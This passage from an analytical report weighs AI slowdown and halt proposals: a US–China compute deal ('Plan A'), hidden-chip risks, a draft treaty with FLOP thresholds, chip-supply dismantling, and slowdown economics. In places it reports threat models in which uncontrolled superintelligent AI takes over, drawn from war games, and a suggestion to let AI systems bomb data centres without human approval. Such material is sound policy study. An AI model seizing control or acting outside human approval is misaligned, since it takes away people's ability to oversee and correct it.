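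Only the chips are reversible, and years of published research are not, so the transparency principle works against this one.

### Whether the United States and China would accept it

China's reason to sign is that it is behind in the race, and Alexander thinks an enforced tie would suit it. Kokotajlo is less sure, because Chinese leaders probably believe that time is on their side. He expects them to want a deal only if they come to fear losing control of AI or realise that they won't catch up. If he had to guess, he would say the United States is less likely than China to want a deal.

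Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms Washington is most likely to refuse are the ones giving China access to American algorithms and its companies time to approach the frontier, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Davidson's figures show the size of the concession. Before the deal, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI compute and China has 8%. By 2040 they have 35% and 20%, so China's share rises from a tenth of the American share to more than half.

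Kokotajlo replies that the United States would still be ahead in compute and that negotiators could add or remove concessions until both sides were satisfied. He also assumes Chinese spies already get many of the algorithms. His reply only partly answers Friedman, who doubts that any terms would satisfy both sides.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different criticism, that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments after they sign. In 2031, for example, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works, which could defeat existing safety methods. Suppose the Chinese regulator allows the research and the US government objects. Kokotajlo expects the two governments to argue, bargain and perhaps threaten tariffs, and he hopes that a more formal process would develop over time. I think the critics are right, because a government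 that lets a rival switch off much of its economy will want to know the rules first. The gap also affects the pace of progress, because nobody has said what happens when one country wants to raise the ceiling and the other doesn't.

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because China would take the offer more seriously and the benefits would start sooner. He expects China to catch up only a little in the meantime, since much of its progress comes from copying American work. As a first step he suggests the 80/20 split of compute, which he guesses would slow progress by 25% to 50%. By the estimate in the previous section, that effect would wear off in a little over a year.

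### Hidden chips

Neither country would trust the other, so the deal would have to work even if both tried to cheat. As in Wenger's proposal, inspectors would follow new chips from the few factories that make them and visit the large data centres that hold most existing ones. They would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The group estimates inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips.

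Smuggling makes this harder, because the Chinese government can't prove that smuggled chips aren't in a secret laboratory if it doesn't know where they went. Kokotajlo would therefore have the US either enforce its chip export controls properly or repeal them.

He estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres would initially cost a few billion dollars to develop and produce, then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Governments could start without it by sending people to check that the chips are switched off, but customers would be unable to use those chips for the 6 to 18 months that a crash programme would need to get the monitoring equipment working.

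The group then assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses it to build the most dangerous AI it can. In one version, the Chinese Communist Party puts smuggled chips under a hydroelectric plant. The group calculates that such a project would take more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

Some readers find that implausibly slow. The leading companies are only about a year from superintelligence when the deal begins, so the hidden project would take over ten years to do one year's work, even though it could read about most new methods as they came out.

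Kokotajlo answers that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could do it in a few months, and today's race would be even more dangerous than he thinks. He adds that Plan A allows governments to let the open projects advance fast enough to stay ahead of a hidden one. His first point is a good reason to want a deal, but it isn't evidence that the deal would hold.

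The dispute depends on how strongly compute affects the speed of AI progress, as a rough calculation shows. According to Davidson, the group estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same rule works in reverse, a hidden project with 1.5% of the chips the open projects would otherwise have used would need about 19 years to do one year of their work. The table also shows the results for a weaker and a stronger effect, and for a deal that collapses after the world's compute has grown 100-fold.

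| Effect of ten times the chips | Time a hidden project needs for one year's work | Time the same work takes after a collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as fast | 3.5 years | 3 months |
| Five times as fast (the group's estimate) | 19 years | 15 days |
| Ten times as fast | 67 years | 4 days |

If the group is right about how much chips matter, "more than a decade" is a reasonable estimate for the hidden project, even allowing for some help from published methods. If chips matter much less, the project could finish before the pause began. If they matter more, hidden projects are hardly a threat, but a collapse of the deal is worse. Plan A therefore faces one danger or the other. It is unclear which, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how well thinking can replace chips pointed in opposite directions.

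### What a collapse would do

Kokotajlo accepts that AI progress could rebound very fast if countries started racing again. They would have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before, and a step that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033.

Davidson expects worse. He calculates from the group's figures that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the group's rule, an intelligence explosion would then be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040, so one that would have lasted a year would last two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also immediately use every method that companies had published but regulators had banned. And because AI would have spread, many more companies and countries would be able to try.

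Whether this makes Plan A a bad idea depends on how dangerous the default path is. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster does little extra harm. But without the plan, a shortage of chips might have prevented an intelligence explosion altogether, in which case the plan could create the danger.

The threat to destroy new data centres is supposed to prevent all this, but Davidson doubts it would. Inspectors might need days to notice a violation, which could be too long. The country that broke the deal might have disabled the shut-off codes and prepared troops to defend its data centres.

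Davidson's main worry is that nobody would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation keeps countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would keep a country from punishing the cheat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough anyway, since factories full of robots could soon replace them. The two countries would have to destroy most of their physical economies. He points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, which cost far less than that would.

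Kokotajlo wants imposing the punishment to require a large sacrifice, so that no government does it over a trade dispute. He thinks a country would go through with it if it believed it was about to lose all its power. He concedes that a government might hold back if the other side's AI was probably safe. Even then, he argues, the world would be better off than without a deal, because scientists would have had several more years to study the problem.

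That seems right for a deal that breaks down late and after real progress on safety. It is less convincing if the deal collapses early. By 2033 the countries would have 100 times the compute but only about three years of extra research, and much of that research would have been on AIs less capable than the ones they were racing to build.

Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This might make the threat more believable, but it would give AI control over an act of war before anyone was sure that AI was safe.

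Davidson's alternative to Plan A is to ban new data centres and let methods improve slowly. Chips are easy to add later if that turns out to be safer, whereas people would fight hard to keep existing data centres. Kokotajlo prefers more chips because new kinds of AI are more likely than extra copies of a familiar kind to defeat existing safety methods. Extra chips would also let companies use designs that are safer but perhaps ten times less efficient. Davidson only leans towards his own version, and he doesn't think the group is sure either.

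### How much a scenario can show

The Bayesian Investor blog post *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026) describes the narrative as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". The narrative is mainly useful for what Kokotajlo calls scenario scrutiny, which means writing out step by step what would happen if people tried a plan. This is a good way to find gaps in a plan, though a coherent story can still be very unlikely. Anyone who has to describe 2033 in detail will notice, for example, that new data centres make a collapse more dangerous, or that inspectors need their equipment years before a treaty.

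The group has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Most started a few months before AI automated AI research, and these usually ended with superintelligent AI that could easily take over. Sometimes the players agreed to shut everything down, but usually too late. About ten games started with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A, and these went much better on average.

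I would not put much weight on that difference, because those ten games skipped what may be the hardest step, and in the others the person playing the AI sometimes decided whether it was safe. The failures are more informative. In roughly two games, governments restricted compute without making research transparent. Safety research made little progress over several years, a new US administration lifted the limits, and AI that nobody could control took over.

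The plan also needs many things to go right. The US government has to want a deal, China has to accept it, inspectors have to find the chips, the deal has to survive at least two US presidential elections, regulators have to judge risks correctly, and researchers have to solve the safety problem. If each of these six had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all six happening would be about 26%. At 60% each, it would be about 5%.

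Such calculations can be too pessimistic. Success at one step makes success at others more likely, since a government determined enough to sign would probably also pay for good inspectors. Many details, such as where the data centres go, could also turn out differently without ruining the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz adds that a future in which nothing unlikely happens is even more unlikely. It is therefore fair to ask how many surprising events the plan needs, but not to object merely because the story contains some.

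"AI 2040: Plan A" gives a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt its plan or something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". These figures are personal judgements, not results from a model, and together they give a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. He is most afraid that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake, probably in the first few years, when they have the least experience. He still prefers the plan to a continued race, in which he thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI.

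Plan A has made little progress towards adoption so far. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project. Xi's visit the same month produced a hotline, which falls far short of joint inspections.

### The group's forecasting record

The best reason to take the group seriously is that its earlier AI forecasts have held up fairly well. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Four years later, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. The verdict is a friendly one, since Alexander, who writes the blog, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, the group's next scenario.

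In *AI 2027*, published in 2025, companies automate AI research in 2027, as Kokotajlo told Lawfare, and an intelligence explosion follows. The scenario ends in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Alexander credits it with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. It also included a controversial forecast that the length of tasks AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially. Kokotajlo thinks this is happening, but it is hard to confirm because the best models are now too capable for METR's test to measure. It is too early to check the scenario's most important predictions.

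The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. An August update shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

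The change in November was much larger. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. This brings the group back to roughly the date in *AI 2027*.

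Forecasters who expected fast progress have generally done well. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and the public were furthest off. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted a top score of only 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, and models reached 94% by September.

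This record makes me trust the group more on how soon AI will reach expert level. It is very little help in judging the group's forecasts about what governments would do, such as whether China would sign a treaty, whether inspectors would find 98.5% of the chips or whether a president would destroy American data centres. Neither Todd's examples nor *AI 2027*'s successes with coding agents test those forecasts.

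The November update also creates a problem for Plan A's timeline. In the story, the deal comes in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. If AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027, the deal comes two years too late. Kokotajlo already worried in July that the story left too little room for an early breakthrough, which is one reason he now wants the United States to start alone. On the new dates, even a US-only start might have to begin with inspectors checking that chips are switched off, because Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare.

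## What a halt would forbid and what would continue

If governments ran out of time to negotiate a slowdown, they could stop new frontier training outright. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement sets no compute limit and assigns no one to enforce one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers including Scher and Abecassis, presents a draft treaty for governments that is intended to provide both.

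### The draft treaty

The team presented its draft at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI progress before AI could automate AI research. The rule for each training run would depend on how much compute it used.

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Needs no approval |
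| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model, so even that would be over the limit. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used more than 500 times the limit. Companies could keep running the models they already had, however large, so for years the best AI available would be whatever existed when the treaty began.

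Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) would have to keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At full capacity, they would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the declared chips to check whether they were running finished models or training new ones.

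The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods would make AI more capable on the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues admit that this is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments would interview these people and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check medium-sized training runs for unapproved methods, which would be signs of a breach of the research ban. Self-driving cars, medical technology and other specialised uses could get exemptions.

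The treaty counts as a pause in this report because it has conditions for ending. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend), and experts would have to agree that their methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project that the whole world could monitor. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The team thinks all this could take decades. Under the draft's voting rules, the United States and China would both have to agree to any change, so if they disagreed about whether AI was safe, the limits would stay and the pause could easily become a halt.

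The team acknowledges that under a halt, people would go without whatever benefits more capable AI would have brought, the AI industry and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might expose secrets. A government could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but the team thinks a race to superintelligence is a greater danger to freedom, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

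The treaty would have to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer would catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. They concede that no government is ready to sign, and suggest starting with transparency measures and building up.

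### Plan S and the end of chip production

*AI 2040* includes a version of a halt, Plan S, in which the United States and China shut down frontier development and keep it shut down. In the AI Futures Project's announcement thread, one of the scenario's authors called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". According to a podcast summary, *AI 2040 Plan S*, existing models would keep running, research on better algorithms would become as taboo as human cloning, and progress would slow at least tenfold. At a tenfold reduction, capability in the running example would double every 40 months and reach about 1.9 after three years, compared with 8 under the slowdown and 1 under a complete halt.

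Plan S allows chip factories to keep expanding, slowly and under regulation. A commenter on the thread calls this a mistake, arguing that the world would have far more compute when the shutdown ended and progress would then be faster than if nobody had stopped.

Some people would therefore get rid of the chips and the factories that make them. An April 2026 blog post, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, points out that governments would have to close only a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, with lenses from Zeiss in Germany. Governments could buy these companies out and pay people a premium to hand in chips. They might have to monitor former engineers, but they would not need mass surveillance. Gwern made a similar argument earlier, in *Slowing Moore's Law*, about delaying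 computer simulations of the human brain, noting that chip factories are vulnerable to governments but not to small groups such as terrorists.

| Proposal | New frontier training | Models already in use | Chip production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Banned only if it would lead to superintelligence | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Draft treaty | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Keep running | Continues, with every AI chip tracked |
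| Plan S | Banned | Keep running | Grows slowly |
| Dismantling | Impossible at today's scale | Mostly lose the chips they run on | Ends for advanced chips |

Dismantling is a rollback, since people would lose much of the AI they now use. The blog post argues that consumers would lose little besides AI itself if a decade of progress in AI hardware were reversed, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently. That may be true of the devices, but much work already depends on AI.

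### What would still get better

The other proposals would still allow several kinds of progress. The draft treaty's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that don't change a trained model, such as prompting. Engineers could still connect an old model to new tools, split a job among several copies, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer.

Such techniques have produced large gains in the past. In 2023, Tom Davidson and three colleagues reviewed them in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converting each gain into the extra training compute that would have raised scores by the same amount. Most techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. Frontier developers have recently increased training compute about fivefold a year. The review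 relied on published results from older models, and some of the techniques involved a little extra training. Today's models already include many of these improvements, so a halt starting now would probably leave smaller gains to find. Different techniques also often improve the same tasks, so their gains cannot simply be multiplied.

Training a model further after pretraining has added much more. In Kaplan's figures, this training put OpenAI's o1 and o3 far above GPT-4o. The draft treaty would rule out most of it by limiting further training of old models to 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for o1's reinforcement learning, so it is hard to know how much of the gain would have been possible within the limit.

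Running a model would also get cheaper. Better algorithms have recently cut the price of a given quality of answer about threefold a year, but some of that drop came from training new, smaller models, which the treaty would restrict. Better chips would keep lowering the price as long as factories made them. If performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, as it has recently, the same money would buy about seven times as much computing after five years. People could spend the savings on using models more or on letting them reason for longer, which often improves the answers.

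Companies could also build specialised systems for uses such as medical imaging, and people would get better at using AI in their work. An accountant who has used the same model for three years knows which tasks to give it and which mistakes to look for, and the firm has had time to change its procedures. I know of no good measurement of how much this helps when the model stays the same, because companies have replaced their models every few months.

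The models people kept could also undermine the halt. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that they wanted to stop before AI could substantially automate AI research, because otherwise governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. If a halt began now, models that already do a lot of AI research would stay in use, so inspectors would have to stop people from using them for that work.

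### Why a fixed limit wears away

A limit on training compute gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is the common estimate. At that rate, after five years a company that stayed within 10^24 FLOP could train a model as good as one that would have needed 243 times as much compute (3^5) at the start. The table compares this with growth of 1.5-fold a year.

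| | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What 10^24 FLOP is worth after 5 years, in starting terms | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| The same after 10 years | 5.9 × 10^28 | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| Limit that would hold capability steady after 5 years | 4 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Time until 10^24 FLOP is worth 100 times as much | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |

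Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If training efficiency triples each year, anyone could legally train models of that quality from scratch in a little over four years, and better ones after that. To prevent this, the coalition would have to cut the limit to 4 × 10^21 FLOP within five years. That is below the level at which monitoring starts under the draft, and 16 H100s could do that much computation in three days.

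The slower rate is probably more accurate for small training runs, because Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past efficiency gains appeared only at large scale. But small models could catch up much faster through distillation from the large models still in use, though they could not get far ahead of them. A fixed limit would therefore first fail to keep frontier-level AI away from people no one is monitoring, and only later fail to stop the best model from improving.

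To last, a halt would have to keep tightening its limits or restrict research too, and the draft treaty does both. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change. If restricting research cut efficiency growth from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the hundredfold gain would take seven years longer.

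Progress in methods can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that could leave the thresholds far too high before anybody noticed. A commenter on Zvi's post about Plan A says that sudden breakthroughs that work with much less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. That is some reassurance over five years, but much less over fifty, because there is more time for one to happen.

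### Whether a halt could last

The most common objection to a halt is that it would break down and leave the world in the same race, or a faster one. This objection depends on the claims that agreements like this don't last, that the hardware needed to break them will spread, and that secret work becomes more valuable when everyone else has stopped.

#### The record of arms control

Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten gives two examples of agreements that ended. START and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades. Tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran "barely made it two years". Alexander thinks an AI agreement would probably fall apart too if governments did nothing for fifty years.

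A halt on AI would need an agreement with independent verification, a kind that governments have almost stopped making. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The United States and Russia have since lost both New START and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which ended in 2019.

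Wan and colleagues suggest a way to get around reluctant great powers. In 2007 a group of countries began negotiating a ban on cluster munitions outside the usual forum, where any state could block a decision. The ban was signed by 111 states, but not by the United States, Russia or China. A treaty without them may still be good enough for cluster munitions, because it can make using them shameful, but a halt on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out most frontier development.

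Some agreements have lasted much longer, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft treaty, uses it as a model because it includes a bargain that let countries that gave up nuclear weapons still have nuclear power. Similarly, countries that gave up frontier training could keep using AI. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined and then left. The world has survived these four additional nuclear powers, but Scher and colleagues think it might not survive a single misaligned superintelligence.

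The Iran deal lost much of its force when the United States withdrew, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Better inspections would not have saved it, and neither it nor START collapsed because inspectors missed cheating. An AI treaty would need both governments to keep supporting it through changes of leadership and unrelated wars.

The odds of success depend heavily on how long that has to continue. If a treaty has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting 10 years, 28% of lasting 25 years and 8% of lasting 50. At 2% a year, the figures are 82%, 60% and 36%. Nobody knows the right rate for AI, but the same treaty could be a reasonable bet for a decade and a poor one for half a century. Plan A also relies on a treaty that lasts about ten years, so the historical record counts against both plans, though more heavily against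 a long halt.

Another objection is that China would sign and cheat from the start. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that American companies would mostly obey the rules while the Chinese Communist Party made sure its own companies broke them, as Germany cheated under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. This is a good argument against a treaty that trusts each government to police itself, but the draft relies on inspectors from both sides, which should work fairly well for large data centres. Inspection would be far less reliable for research, because a government can forbid its scientists to publish an idea much more easily than it can prove to a rival that nobody is working on one.

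#### The spread of hardware

Chips would keep getting cheaper unless governments halted chip development. If performance per dollar rose 49% each year, the computing power of 16 H100s would fall from $500,000 to about $9,000 in ten years. Many people could then afford a cluster at the draft's limit, and with better methods they could use it to train much more capable models. At some point, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

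The largest successful training run across many separate locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. But 0.1% of Grok 4's training compute is around 5 × 10^23 FLOP, 50 times the level at which the draft requires approval. Developers could therefore already use decentralised training to get round a halt that set its limits this low, even though they can't yet use it to train models at frontier scale.

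Ending chip production would deal with this problem most directly. The commenter who proposed it on the AI Futures Project's thread expects that if the agreement failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the factories and train cutting-edge AI again, and could use that time to revive the deal. Another contributor, from Lightcone, thinks heavy limits on chip supply could often gain 15 to 30 years even if research continued. These personal estimates are plausible for factories that depend on the knowledge of thousands of specialists, but less so if AI can help rebuild them. The draft treaty leaves chips and factories in place, and its authors admit that a country that broke it might therefore succeed before anyone could stop it.

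#### Secret projects

A hidden project gains more from a halt than from a slowdown, because nobody else is advancing. A member of the AI Futures Project imagines the world in 2040, ten years after governments dismantled chip production. A secret laboratory with 100,000 chips has made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. It would be far ahead of the public frontier, whereas under Plan A the same laboratory would be well behind.

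The commenter who wants to dismantle production gives several reasons to worry less about a hidden laboratory. Most AI chips probably break after about five years of use, so the laboratory would need a secret supply of new ones. The commenter gives spies a better than 70% chance of finding it, and expects that governments that had already destroyed their own factories would be willing to bomb it. The laboratory also could not copy new methods from public research, because there would be hardly any. Even a very capable AI would have less to work with, because there would be few chips and robots for it to take over.

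Another participant objects that fear of AI doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, since each government would still gain power from having a slightly better AI than its rival. On balance, the secret-project argument seems strong against a halt that leaves chip factories running, but weaker against one that closes them.

### Slowing down or shutting down

Kokotajlo prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because he expects a shutdown to collapse, and partly because a slowdown can keep public projects ahead of secret ones. He also told 80,000 Hours that a slowdown lets the world reach AI that is capable enough to transform the economy but, he thinks, still weak enough to control. A halt at today's level would prevent most of that economic transformation.

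He isn't firmly attached to this view. He says advocates of Plan S would call him too pessimistic about getting everyone to agree, and that they may be right. He might switch if a shutdown proved more feasible and more stable. He doesn't put much trust in what people in Washington say is politically possible, because they know what is feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible after AI has changed things for a few years. He also thinks a shutdown might be even better than Plan A at preventing power from concentrating in a few hands.

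Advocates of a halt can argue that it would require far fewer judgements that could end in catastrophe, which is a stronger argument than optimism about diplomacy. Plan A requires regulators to decide repeatedly whether a more capable system is safe, and Kokotajlo most fears that they will decide wrongly. Under a halt, regulators would mostly have to count chips and computation. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so governments should stop development well before that point.

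They also doubt Plan A's central assumption, that AIs as good as top human experts can solve alignment. Any AI capable of solving it may be too dangerous to build. If so, the extra capability Plan A allows would mostly add risk.

Kokotajlo thinks a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. Some supporters of a halt hope to use the time to raise human intelligence, through genetics for example, but he replies that a large increase across the whole population would take at least 40 years. Without expert-level AI to help, a halt would therefore probably have to last several times as long as Plan A. The longer duration strengthens the case for ending chip production, which offers the best protection if the agreement fails but would also take away most of the AI people already use.

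## Work, income and daily life under a slowdown

A slowdown in AI would not necessarily slow the economy. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project expects the 2030s to bring the fastest economic growth in history, the end of most paid work and a yearly payment large enough to make every American rich. In mainstream economic forecasts, which don't account for a treaty, AI adds less than two percentage points a year to growth. Which forecast is right matters a great deal to ordinary people, because the payment depends on the fast growth, while many of the job losses could happen without it.

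### What Plan A's 2030s would be like

In the scenario, growth takes off in 2032, three years after the US–China deal. 80,000 Hours quotes the group as saying that if all periods in history were ranked by how much they felt like a slowdown, "this one would be dead last". Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers". On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that their slow world would move faster than the fast one most AI enthusiasts imagine, and that someone hoping for double-digit growth in the 2030s would get triple-digit growth.

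Accounts of the plan give different figures, partly because the group keeps revising it. In *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto (2026) checked the text in October and corrected several numbers from his July summary.

| | Accounts from July | Scenario text in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic growth | About 85% in 2032–33 | About 50% in 2032 |
| Americans in paid work | 8% by 2036–37 | 52% in 2033, 17% in 2038 |
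| Dividend per American adult | $25,000 in 2033, $1.6 million in 2035 | $45,000 in 2032, about $1 million in 2035, $10 million in 2040 |

Both growth figures may be right. The 85% probably refers to the following year, since critics were already attacking the 50% in mid-July. The employment figures are harder to reconcile, but on either account most adults stop working within about five years. AIs and robots do about 20% of all work, weighted by economic value, in 2032 and about 85% in 2035.

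The AI Futures Project's economic model projects that world output will grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year, according to a footnote that a reader quotes under the group's announcement. Hamamoto notes that the group is unsure of these numbers. It is confident only that AI will transform the economy and that governments could build up enormous public funds from it.

#### Permits and the dividend

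Governments in the scenario decide that growth is too fast to be safe and limit it to about one doubling a year. They do this with tradable permits, much as some governments limit pollution. Governments fix the total number of permits, and companies bid for one for each unit of compute or robots they want to add. In the United States, most of the money from these bids goes to adults as the citizens' dividend.

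One reason for the limit is that small differences in growth soon become large differences in power. In Alexander's example, if America grows 150% a year and China grows 100%, after ten years the American economy has grown about nine times as much as the Chinese one. Countries therefore also agree to keep AI-driven growth inside special economic zones that all of them can monitor, which also keeps 200-storey factories away from people's homes.

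The dividend figures are in 2025 dollars, adjusted for a huge fall in prices. Suppose average prices fall by 90%. A cheque for $100,000 would then buy what $1 million bought in 2025, so the group would report it as $1 million. But AI makes office work and manufactured goods very cheap, while things nobody can make more of, such as land, get more expensive. At 2025 prices, the cheque would buy a million dollars' worth of furniture, software and legal advice, but less than $100,000 worth of land in a popular city.

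The economy in the scenario probably could not pay this much. US output was about $30 trillion in 2025. If it grew 3% a year through 2031, 50% in 2032, 85% in 2033, and then doubled in each of the next two years, it would reach roughly $400 trillion in 2035. A million dollars for each of about 276 million adults is $276 trillion, nearly 70% of that output. The earlier figure of $1.6 million each would exceed the whole economy. Rapid growth might begin before 2032, which would make the payments easier to afford. Otherwise, permit fees would have to take most of what AIs and robots earn, leaving little for the companies that own them.

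#### Homes, medicine, politics and belief

Kokotajlo expects people's material needs to be "more than met". In his account, large numbers of robots would put up new apartment buildings within a few years, and anyone who wanted a nice home could have one "in some location". But if land becomes more expensive, people could have better homes than today's and still be unable to afford one where they want to live.

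The scenario's AIs also cure various diseases, and Alexander talks about a cancer cure by 2035. Expert-level AI could plausibly design drugs that fast, but doctors wouldn't know the 20-year effects of a drug first used in 2035 until 2055, a limit Anthropic has also pointed out.

Kokotajlo is much less sure about politics and belief. He expects today's political factions to be destroyed and rebuilt around new disputes. Some ideologies would fade and others would form around ideas that AIs had discovered, as the Industrial and Scientific Revolutions changed religion and government as well as wealth. People would still think at their ordinary speed, which would slow social change, but it would be very rapid by human standards because they would talk all day to assistants that think 100 times faster. Asked whether people would experience it positively, he answered, "Oh, no", and said it would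 be bewildering and scary. He thinks the abundance would be popular and that the rest depends on policy.

### How copies of AI could speed up growth

Kokotajlo expects such fast growth because copies of expert-level AI would act as extra workers and could double in number once or twice a year, while the human population grows by a couple of per cent at most.

An artificial workforce equal to 1% of the human workforce would have to grow 100-fold to match it, which takes 6.6 doublings (2^6.6 ≈ 100). That would take about 3.3 years at two doublings a year and 6.6 years at one. The table shows the growth of the two workforces combined over the following year, assuming the number of human workers stays the same.

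| Size of the artificial workforce | Growth if it doubles once a year | Growth if it doubles twice a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of the human workforce | 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 9% | 27% |
| Equal | 50% | 150% |
| Ten times as large | 91% | 273% |

If output rises in line with the total workforce, human and artificial, the effect is hard to see for several years and then becomes very large. If the artificial workforce doubles every year, the economy grows 50% in the year after it matches the human workforce in size, which is the scenario's figure for 2032. Growth reaches 85% once there are almost six artificial workers for every human.

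The group's figures for 2033 would put the artificial workforce past that point for desk work. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that the scenario has 60 million AI agents running continuously at 20 times human speed. That equals 1.2 billion people working nonstop, or about 5 billion working a 40-hour week, which is more than the world's human workforce. At first the agents could do only desk jobs, because physical work would require robots.

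Slowing progress in AI capability would not slow the economy much, because Plan A limits how capable each copy of an AI may be but does little to limit the number of copies until the permits take effect.

### What could hold growth back

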